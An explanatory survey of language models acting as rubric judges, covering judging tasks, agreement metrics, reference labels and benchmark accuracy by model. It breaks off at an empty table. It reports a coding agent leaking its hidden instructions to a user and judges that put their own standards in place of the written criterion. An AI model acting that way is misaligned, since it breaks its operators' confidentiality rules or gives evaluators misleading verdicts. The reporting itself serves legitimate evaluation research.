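# Language models as judges applying written rubrics, and how model size affects them

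## What a rubric judge is and where the practice came from

A rubric judge is a language model that reads a written requirement and a piece of work, usually text or actions from another model, and decides whether the work meets the requirement. AI developers use these judges to score benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and to supply the rewards used to train models. Teachers graded with rubrics long before language models did.

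*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, condensed from a real case. A coding agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets from a project's settings file and not to mention this rule to the user. A user who is debugging asks it to open the file and paste in a payment key. The agent correctly refuses, but it discloses the hidden instruction by citing the workspace's strict rule against exposing secrets.

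The judge then had to decide whether the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions in messages the user can see. The correct answer is no. The judge answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets, which was good behaviour but not the behaviour it had to assess.

That question is a *criterion*, a single requirement. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, sometimes with weights or descriptions of levels. The judge's yes is its *verdict* on one criterion for one piece of work. The no is the *reference label*, the decision researchers treat as correct when they test a judge. Reference labels normally come from people. Here, two groups labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

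The judge receives all its information about the case as text in a prompt. For coding agents, the prompt begins with the judge's task, which is to evaluate how an agent follows instructions. It then gives the tools the agent could use, the full record of its messages and actions, and the criterion. Next, it instructs the judge to inspect every message from the assistant, including tool calls, and return "success" if the assistant clearly followed the requirement, or "fail" if it violated the requirement or ignored it where it applied. The judge replies in a fixed format with a brief explanation and one of those two words. A program reads the word, and the explanation is for people. The records in this dataset averaged 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about as long as a short book. One revealing sentence can be anywhere in them.

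Most rubrics have many criteria. *Per-criterion judging* sends each criterion to the model in a separate call. *Whole-rubric judging* sends the full list in one call, and the model still returns one verdict for each criterion.

### Four judging tasks

Researchers use "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) for at least four different jobs, and a model that does one well may do another badly.

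The opening case is the simplest kind of criterion, a *binary* one that the work either meets or doesn't. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no criteria because people can label them reproducibly, while grades need a well-designed scale and much more subjective calibration.

With an *ordinal* criterion, the judge places the work on ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 for the grammar of an essay. It then has to match where human raters draw the line between a 3 and a 4, and a written description of the levels may not settle that. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the same judges on both kinds of criterion in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the human majority on 79.6% of yes-or-no criteria for medical chatbot replies, but it picked the human level only 29.8% of the time on essays by English learners. A longer scale leaves more ways to be wrong,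 which explains part of the drop. It doesn't explain all of it, because single human raters reached 51.4% on the same essays when checked against the average of their colleagues.

Choosing the better of two answers requires no absolute standard, which can be an advantage for people as well as models. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes an experiment in which practising attorneys graded answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The attorneys recovered the intended order almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored the answers against a rubric. A GPT-5.4 judge also followed the attorneys' orderings more closely when comparing pairs than when using the rubric. However, a pairwise choice can't show whether either answer is good enough or which requirement the losing answer failed.

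When a judge compares two answers directly, its choice doesn't reliably match the scores it gives them. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a contradiction whenever the higher-scored answer did not win the direct comparison, or the judge preferred one of two answers with equal scores. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as judge, they found contradictions in 23% of pairs. They attribute this mainly to the five-point scale, on which answers of different quality get the same score.

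A test of GPT-5 fits that explanation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the model scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to choose between two answers directly, it almost always picked one, and its choices recovered differences that the scores had hidden. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a worse result for two smaller models. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, yet it named winners, and on many of the near-tied questions the winner changed from run to run. The stronger model may detect real differences where the weaker one guesses, but this is speculative because the two experiments also differ in other ways.

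One answer can be better than another because people prefer it or because it is correct. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on pairs in which one answer was objectively correct and the other wrong. A judge built on the newer GPT-4o scored about 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

This matters when reading the older literature, because most of it concerns pairwise choice. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) points out that researchers documented the best-known biases mainly in judges that compare two answers. These biases favor whichever answer comes first, longer answers and the judge's own writing. A judge that sees one answer and a fixed rubric may share some of them, but that needs a separate test.

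In the remaining task, the judge also receives a correct answer and only has to decide whether the candidate's answer matches it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges on very hard exam questions with verified answers, and they were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because the judges' own majority verdict became the reference label whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 items. The task is still easier than grading without a correct answer, since a judge can tell whether two answers match even when it could not solve the question itself.

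An early experiment shows how much a reference solution can help a judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it.

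Real grading often combines these jobs. The maths judges in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) have a reference answer, but they must also identify missing steps in a student's solution and decide how much partial credit it deserves. A high score for matching final answers would be little evidence that a judge can do either.

### Size, reasoning and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model's size is its number of parameters. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, often include this number in their names, as in Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion but uses about 3 billion per token. Vendors rarely publish the size of closed models, so researchers use price instead, which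 is at best a rough guide to size. Rao and Callison-Burch did this when they compared each vendor's fast, cheap model with its more expensive one.

Many current models can also *reason*, which means they generate intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they give a verdict. Vendors offer a setting, usually called "reasoning effort", for how much of this a model does. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right. In the coding prompt described above, the explanation comes before the word "success" or "fail" and can influence it. The prompt that Peng and colleagues used for research reports puts the yes or no first, so the written justification can't change it, and any useful reasoning has to happen before the reply begins.

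*Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, after a long first phase on huge amounts of general text. Every chatbot has been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A *general-purpose model* has had no fine-tuning specifically for judging and becomes a judge only through its prompt. A *fine-tuned judge* has also been trained on examples of judging. A newer variant, the *decision model*, writes no text and returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, including Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

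### From general principles to checklists

Before model judges, one way researchers graded open-ended text was with word-overlap metrics. The standard ones, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text, so a good summary that uses different words from the reference scores badly. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared such metrics with human ratings of news summaries. The best version of ROUGE had an average rank correlation of about 0.2 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while the paper's GPT-4 judge reached 0.51.

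Paying people to do the evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) add that human evaluation is hard to repeat, because the same raters may not be available again, and if they are, they have already seen the material.

The cost gap between human and model judges has grown. Peng and colleagues' 2,458 reference labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $24,500 at US rates, or $10 a label. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most expensive of the three fast judges that Rao and Callison-Burch ran, judged about 5,000 criteria in 16 minutes for about $20. The human labels cost more than two thousand times as much per item, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human figure covers double labelling of texts that were often far longer.

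Developers used models as judges in training before this became a common way to score benchmarks. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) describes how Anthropic used one to make a chatbot less harmful. The chatbot wrote two replies to a provocative request. A second model then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both replies and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The probabilities the second model assigned to options A and B became the label for that pair. Anthropic trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these comparisons, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and used its scores as the chatbot's reward. The judge applied a written standard, but a very general one, and it still compared two replies at a time.

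Three papers in 2023 applied the practice to evaluation. Chiang and Lee gave models the same instructions and questions that human evaluators receive, and had them rate 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. Three English teachers and the two strongest models rated the human stories higher, while two weaker models showed no clear preference. Even a strong model's ratings of individual stories matched the teachers' only loosely.

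Liu and colleagues came closer to a modern rubric judge. Their prompt gave the model a written criterion and a scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5. The model wrote its own list of evaluation steps, then filled in a form with a score. Because models tend to answer in whole numbers and to overuse one of them, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives a 3 a probability of 60% and a 2 a probability of 40%, the final score is 2.6.

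Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name and its best-known justification. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on open-ended chat more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They measured preferences between pairs of answers from 2023 chatbots, but people have often used the result to support much broader claims.

The next step was to write a separate checklist for every task. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 clinical conversations, and a judge checks the replies against them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used such checklists for training. A model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and rated the importance of each. In one version, a judge checks every criterion separately, and the training reward is the weight of the criteria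 met divided by the total weight. A reply that meets two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each) but misses an important one (0.7) earns 2.0 out of 2.7, or 0.74.

Researchers have adopted model judges faster than they have validated them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a recent analysis of text generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using a model judge had explicitly validated it against human judgment.

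## How a judge's accuracy is measured

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. Of these, 679 used a model judge, and 254 of those (37%) validated it by comparing it with human judgment. The "under 8%" figure uses the wrong denominator because it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to validate. Still, 37% is low. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison, although about three quarters of them had used both to measure at least one of the same criteria.

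Researchers validate a judge by scoring its verdicts against reference labels. The same verdicts can look excellent or worthless depending on the metric, and the labels also contain errors.

### Scores for yes-or-no verdicts

Accuracy is the number of correct verdicts divided by the total number of verdicts. It is misleading when most criteria have the same answer. If a work meets 90 of 100 criteria, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate, even though it finds none of the 10 unmet criteria. A judge that is right about 81 of the 90 met criteria and 9 of the 10 unmet ones has the same accuracy.

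Balanced accuracy works out the accuracy on each kind of criterion separately and averages the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (met criteria judged met ÷ all met criteria + unmet criteria judged unmet ÷ all unmet criteria)

Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge would match the labels if it kept its overall pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. Judge B passes 82 criteria (81 correctly and 1 incorrectly), while 90 are labeled as passes. At random, the verdict and the label would both be a pass 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8% of the time and both be a fail 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 75.6%. Judge B's actual agreement is 90%, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or about 0.59. Judge A's chance agreement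 is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Met criteria judged correctly | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Unmet criteria judged correctly | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| Leniency | 100% | 10% |

The last row shows the direction of the errors, which the three scores above it leave out. Judge A wrongly passes work in all ten of its errors, but judge B does so in only one of its ten.

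Plain accuracy is the right score when the test has the same mix of met and unmet criteria as the judge's real job, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Balanced accuracy is better for comparing judges on lopsided data. In the coding half of Peng and colleagues' dataset, the agents met 698 of 843 criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have an accuracy of 83%. But balanced accuracy is noisier, because the few cases in the rarer class determine half the score. In the earlier example, one more mistake on an unmet criterion lowers the score by 5 points, while one more on a met criterion lowers it by about half a point.

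Kappa is most useful for comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other on the same items. Comparing kappas across datasets can mislead, because kappa changes with the proportion of met and unmet criteria. If half the criteria were unmet and judge B were still right on 90% of each kind, its kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.80. The two groups that labelled Peng and colleagues' data had a raw agreement of 90.4%, almost the same as judge B's raw agreement. Their kappa was higher, at 0.81, because met and unmet labels were nearly even in the dataset as a whole (1,329 to 1,129).

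### Scores for levels

When a judge places work on levels, exact accuracy treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* penalises each error by the square of its distance, so missing by two levels counts four times as much as missing by one:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between judge and label ÷ average squared distance under random pairing)

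If four essays have labels 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, its exact accuracy is zero. Its rank correlation is a perfect 1, because that measure depends only on the order. The squared distance between score and label is 1 for every essay, and would average 3.5 if the scores were paired with the labels at random, so the quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71.

This judge would be fine for ranking essays but bad at deciding which ones pass. So *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about German law, reports correlation, the average size of the judge's errors, and a separate kappa at the pass mark.

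The example judge has a severity offset of −1. A judge with an offset near zero can still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared judges with TextBlob, a simple program that rates sentiment with word lists and rules. TextBlob's average offset from human ratings was 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 for the judges, but its errors on individual sentences were larger.

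A high correlation can also come entirely from items that are easy to judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays. All 29 raters gave similar marks on 12 of the items, but the examiners split one against two on the other three. Two models correlated highly with the lone examiner over all 15 items, yet their marks on the three contested items fell between that examiner's and the other two's. The overall correlation was therefore no guide to how the models marked the contested items, where the choice of judge would matter.

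A judge that has passed a test of overall quality may still be poor at scoring the individual criteria in a rubric. Yang and colleagues read 70 papers by hand and found moderately high correlations between judges and people on overall quality, but median correlations of around 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence.

### Where reference labels come from

Peng and colleagues used double annotation with adjudication, meaning they collected two sets of labels and rechecked wherever the two differed. The written rules told annotators to accept paraphrases and to mark a criterion as met only on positive evidence. Because the researchers rechecked only the disagreements, any error that both groups made is still in the labels. They also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Judges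 in everyday use have to handle criteria like that, so they may be less accurate there.

When the quality being judged is a matter of degree, researchers often average the scores of several raters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 people rate each sentence for sentiment and 15 rate each for toxicity. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it also hides disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, an average of 4 may mean that everyone chose 4, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7.

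Averages also need rounding if the judge must choose a whole level, and the rounding rule can change the conclusion. In the English learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the average ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. They rounded these up, and measured against the rounded averages, Perplexity's Decider was too strict by 0.46 levels. The same verdicts were too strict by 0.23 levels against the unrounded averages, and their offset was only +0.004 when halves were rounded down.

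The cheapest way to label test criteria is to have models do it. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test of 3,486 criteria. Four models first judged whole rubrics, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and those that now got a unanimous verdict became an easy set. The rest went to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which read the first four models' arguments and ruled independently. If the two agreed, their ruling became the label in a hard set; otherwise, the researchers dropped the criterion.

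Two people then checked a random sample of 160 criteria and agreed with the labels on 85% of them. A judge that reproduced those people's decisions exactly would score only about 85% on the test. Label errors also lower the scores of imperfect judges. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a judge that is actually right 90% of the time will score 82%.

Label errors that models share are worse than random ones, because they raise the scores of judges that make the same errors. o3 helped set the labels and then came first on the hard set. No label there contradicts o3's own ruling, so wherever it was consistently wrong, it still got credit and any judge that disagreed lost credit. Its lead may still partly reflect better judgement, because it was also the best single judge on disputed criteria that people had labelled, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with a similar advantage came well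 behind it on the hard set.

The answer-matching test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff is even more circular, since most of its labels came from the judge set-ups being tested. All 60 set-ups agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so each automatically scored 100% on those items. At least 54 of the 60 agreed on another 124. The average accuracy would have been at least 90% even if every set-up had failed on all 47 remaining items, so the reported 96.5% should be compared with that minimum.

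### The human reference

A judge's score means little without a human score on the same items. Peng and colleagues scored their two groups of annotators against the final labels. On the coding records, the hired annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%. The published human reference is the average, 90.5%, so a judge with 89% would fall below the reference but above the internal group. The comparison favours the annotators, because their own labels were used to produce the final ones.

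More often the comparison favours the judge, because researchers tend to compare the judge with the pooled opinion of several raters but each rater with only one or two colleagues. Suppose that three raters and a judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts and make their mistakes independently. Two raters will agree 68% of the time (64% when both are right and 4% when both are wrong). The majority of the three raters is right 89.6% of the time, and the judge will agree with it 74% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is therefore six points higher than the raters', although all four are equally accurate.

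Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found this effect in real data. Five judges and three human raters scored answers in eight Indian languages on how well they carried out the task. The judges' average correlation with a single rater was 0.418, below the 0.474 between raters. Their correlation with the mean of all three raters was 0.519, which made them seem to outperform the humans. The researchers then compared the judges and one held-out rater with the mean of the other two raters. In this like-for-like comparison, the judges again did worse, with a correlation of roughly 0.49 compared with 0.55 for the held-out rater.

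A judge can even score above the human reference by detecting something other than quality. On a set of long answers to questions from Reddit, Rao and Callison-Burch's human raters matched the average of their colleagues 55.4% of the time, and every judge matched the labels more often than that. A baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer scored 68.1%, about as well as the judges.

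### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree when they apply the same criterion, so the human reference for a judge's accuracy is often low. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Each case paired one chatbot reply with one criterion, and the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. About 94% of cases had only two graders, so nearly every split is a tie. Any decision a judge makes on a tie matches one physician and contradicts the other, so even an ideal judge would agree with individual physicians only about 89% of the time.

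Most of the variance in physicians' verdicts (81.8%) was specific to the case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strictly they grade, for only 2.4%. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, 13.4% where the medicine itself was ambiguous, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Fuller test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may be physicians contradicting themselves, but how much is unknown because nobody graded the same case twice.

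Researchers must also decide how to handle ties. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, dropped them, which left about 650 of 799 HealthBench verdicts for comparing judges with physicians. This is reasonable, but the resulting score covers only the cases physicians found clear enough to settle.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Agreement between judges can be measured without expensive human labels, but it doesn't establish that the judges are accurate. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judges, which had kappas of 0.58 to 0.77 with one another, and takes this as support for treating their majority verdict as a stable measurement. The verdict may be stable, but the strictest judge passed 41.7% of the items and the most lenient 63.5%, and we can't tell from their agreement which pass rate is closer to the truth.

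Judges may agree because they all recognise quality or because they share the same mistaken habits, and their agreement alone doesn't show which. To distinguish the two, Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the judges' agreement with people. For whether an answer's language was acceptable, the judges' average correlation with each other was 0.356, almost identical to the 0.357 between human raters, but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.207. For how well the answer carried out the task, which is easier to verify, the correlation between judges and people was 0.418, about twice as high.

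Human raters have shared habits too, so it is useful to test judges against real events. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of something. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results.

Raising agreement among judges doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Han and Kim identified the parts of a rubric for news summaries on which five judges disagreed most, and had a model rewrite those parts more clearly. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The rewriting model had no access to the experts' ratings, so it could choose one reading of an unclear phrase but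 couldn't check whether the experts had used the same one.

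## How accurately current models apply a given criterion

On clear yes-or-no criteria, the best general-purpose judges now make about as many mistakes as trained human annotators. They are less accurate when the evidence is spread through a long record. They also judge some broad qualities poorly, but experts often disagree about those, so it is harder to say who is wrong.

### Research reports and coding records

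The most direct evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested 18 models as judges on their dataset, RuVerBench. It has 1,615 criteria for reports written by AI research agents and 843 for records of coding agents working on 210 tasks in software projects. The reports average 7,100 tokens. The records are about seven times as long, and some run to 180 turns. The researchers gave each model one criterion per call. They switched on reasoning for every model that had it and used a high setting for many.

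| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 91.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 88.9 | 77.1 |
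| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open, 2024) | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The figures are balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%. The best judge scores between the two groups of annotators on both reports and coding. Gemini is the best judge on reports, with 94.7% against an average of 94.5% for the two groups, and GPT-5.4 is the best on coding, with 89.4% against 90.5%.

The coding gap is too small to mean much, because one or two verdicts could account for GPT-5.4's shortfall. Only 145 of the coding criteria are unmet, and the overall score gives equal weight to four categories of very different sizes. If the unmet criteria are spread in proportion to category size, the two smallest categories have about 16 each, and a single verdict on one of those moves the overall score by 0.8 points.

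The hired annotators, a more demanding comparison, did almost as well on coding records as on reports, although the coding team was chosen for its technical skills and its labels helped set the final ones. Gemini scored 8 points lower on coding records than on reports, and Qwen3.5-9B scored more than 16 points lower. So a careful, qualified reader can find the evidence in these records, but most model judges miss some of it. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the records' length and structure, which includes failed attempts, backtracking and repairs. That is plausible, but the coding criteria also differ from the report criteria in subject and in how often they are met, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

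A judge with a balanced accuracy of 89.4% can still be wrong in more than a third of its "fail" verdicts. Suppose it is right on 89.4% of met criteria and 89.4% of unmet ones. The coding data has many more met criteria than unmet ones, so the judge would correctly fail about 130 criteria and wrongly fail about 74.

Peng and colleagues ran the closed models in April and May 2026, and newer ones have come out since. The ranking of the judges doesn't depend much on which coding agent produced the work. When the researchers ranked the judges separately on each agent's records, the rankings correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.89.

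The category scores show where typical judges lose accuracy. The last column averages every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, which was close to guessing on reports.

| Category | What the criteria concern | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Average of 17 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | Structure and required placement | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.8 |
| Reports: numbers | Counts, dates and limits | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.4 |
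| Reports: facts | Claims and evidence the report should contain | 93.8 | 91.0 | 88.8 |
| Reports: logic | Reasoning, causes and conditions | 95.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Coding: task | Requested behaviour and code changes | 84.7 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| Coding: planning | Progress through the steps, to-do lists | 83.7 | 92.6 | 81.0 |
| Coding: rules | Safety, project and communication rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 78.6 |
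| Coding: tools | Tool calls, settings and results | 90.3 | 89.7 | 77.1 |

When grading reports, the average judge scores 6 points higher on format criteria than on logic criteria. Gemini does equally well on both, so the difficulty isn't inherent in criteria about reasoning. Judges differ most on tool-use criteria, where the two leaders score about 90% and GPT-OSS-20B scores 59.2%. These criteria often require the judge to compare the agent's request to a tool with the tool's output, which may be thousands of tokens into the record.

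A high score in the "facts" category means that the judge can tell whether a report makes a claim, not whether the claim is true. The judge sees only the question and the report, and is prompted to decide whether the report covers the criterion.

### How strong judges go wrong

Peng and colleagues read through the strongest models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In the first, the judge passes a response that only partly meets the criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row about a particular study to give the study's title, the result of a statistical test called an F-test, and its findings on industry diversification. The row lacked these items but gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B passed it, apparently because it was informative.

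Stronger judges make the same mistake in longer texts. One criterion required all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023. Gemini passed the report because it stated the right time frame, but missed the older evidence it used. In a coding record, another criterion required the agent to merge similar tests into one test that takes different inputs. GPT-5.4 saw that the agent had merged some tests but overlooked the repetitive ones that remained.

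The opposite error is to add a requirement. A report described filters that stop GitHub's coding assistant from reproducing public code, which was enough to satisfy the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report because it never explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard, which the criterion didn't require.

Some mistakes fit neither description well. One criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a record in English because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually polite, but the judge applied its own idea of good behaviour instead of the written criterion. The judge in the leaked-instruction case did much the same when it rewarded the agent for refusing to reveal secrets.

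A judge that is strict on one kind of material may be lenient on another. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory or applied rules whose conditions had not been met. Gemini and Claude were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both accepted partial reasoning and near matches, while Claude was stricter.

The three models also make mostly different mistakes. The average overlap between their sets of errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that a judge's errors depend more on the model than on how hard the criterion is. But the overlap is larger than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either one makes, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, independently, would have an overlap of about 4%, and two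 that are each wrong 13% of the time would have an overlap of about 7%. So some criteria seem to be hard for all three models.

### Criteria on which judges disagree

Pan and colleagues sought out those hard cases for RubricEval, a benchmark that tests judges on chatbot replies to detailed instructions. The judges date from 2024 and 2025. On the easy set of 2,034 criteria, Qwen3-235B reached a balanced accuracy of 89.9% and GPT-4o reached 84.4%. On the hard set of 1,452 criteria, their scores fell to 63.9% and 56.0%.

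The scores on the hard items may be unreliable, because some of the judges were among the four models whose disagreements were used to select those items or the two that labeled them.

| Judge | Hard-set score | Part in building the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8 | Supplied labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9 | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | Supplied labels |
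| GPT-5.1 | 72.3 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | Selected items by disagreeing |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.2 | An experimental version selected items by disagreeing |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | Selected items by disagreeing |

When four judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, at most three of them can be right. The four selecting models therefore can't have averaged more than 75% on the hard items at the time of selection, however good they are in general. The easy set inflates their scores, because its labels are the verdicts on which the same four models agreed. In a side experiment on a sample of the data, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on easy items and 63.2% on hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's last place is thus poor evidence that it judges worse than GPT-OSS-120B. But selection doesn't explain every low score, since GPT-4o had no part in it and did almost as badly.

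Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is probably the most informative of the top scores, because the model had no part in selecting or labelling the items. It may also be close to the highest meaningful score, since only about 85% of the labels passed the human check.

The hard set also covers only 7% of the 20,685 criteria that Pan and colleagues started with. On a separate set of human-labelled criteria, the four models' verdict was right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time when they didn't. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should check the verdict.

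Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types. Most judges did worse on five of these than on related types: staying on topic, following a format, meeting general quality requirements, completing a specified task, and keeping up a role, such as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. The differences are modest. Averaged over the four judges in this comparison, accuracy ranged from 74.7% for completing a task to 82.5% for handling earlier turns of a conversation correctly, with an overall average of 79.1%.

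Pan and colleagues suggest that most of the five lack clear-cut standards. This fits roles and general quality, but not every task criterion. One of their examples asks whether the model changed every instance of one phrase in a text to another. This standard is clear-cut, and a simple search would settle it. But a language model judge has to find every instance, and missing one can make its verdict wrong.

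### Agreement with professionals

In law, finance and medicine, researchers usually have no settled answer to check a model's judgments against, so they test whether the model agrees with an expert as often as another expert would.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 legal and financial questions with 19,356 criteria written by professionals. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models grade replies to 101 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other on kappa (0.605 against 0.589) and slightly lower on macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight (0.802 against 0.813). The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

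*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 verdicts about financial reports. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, against three legal experts on answers about Chinese law. The model agreed with an expert 79.4% of the time.

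Two medical studies used a small set of defined ratings. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model and two ophthalmologists, one senior and one junior, rated 640 answers to patients' questions about their eyes. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an LLM judge and physicians sorted answers to questions about surgery into four clearly defined categories. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), Rwandan clinicians and five models instead scored medical answers on a five-level scale.

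| Study | Judge–expert kappa | Expert–expert kappa |
|---|---|---|
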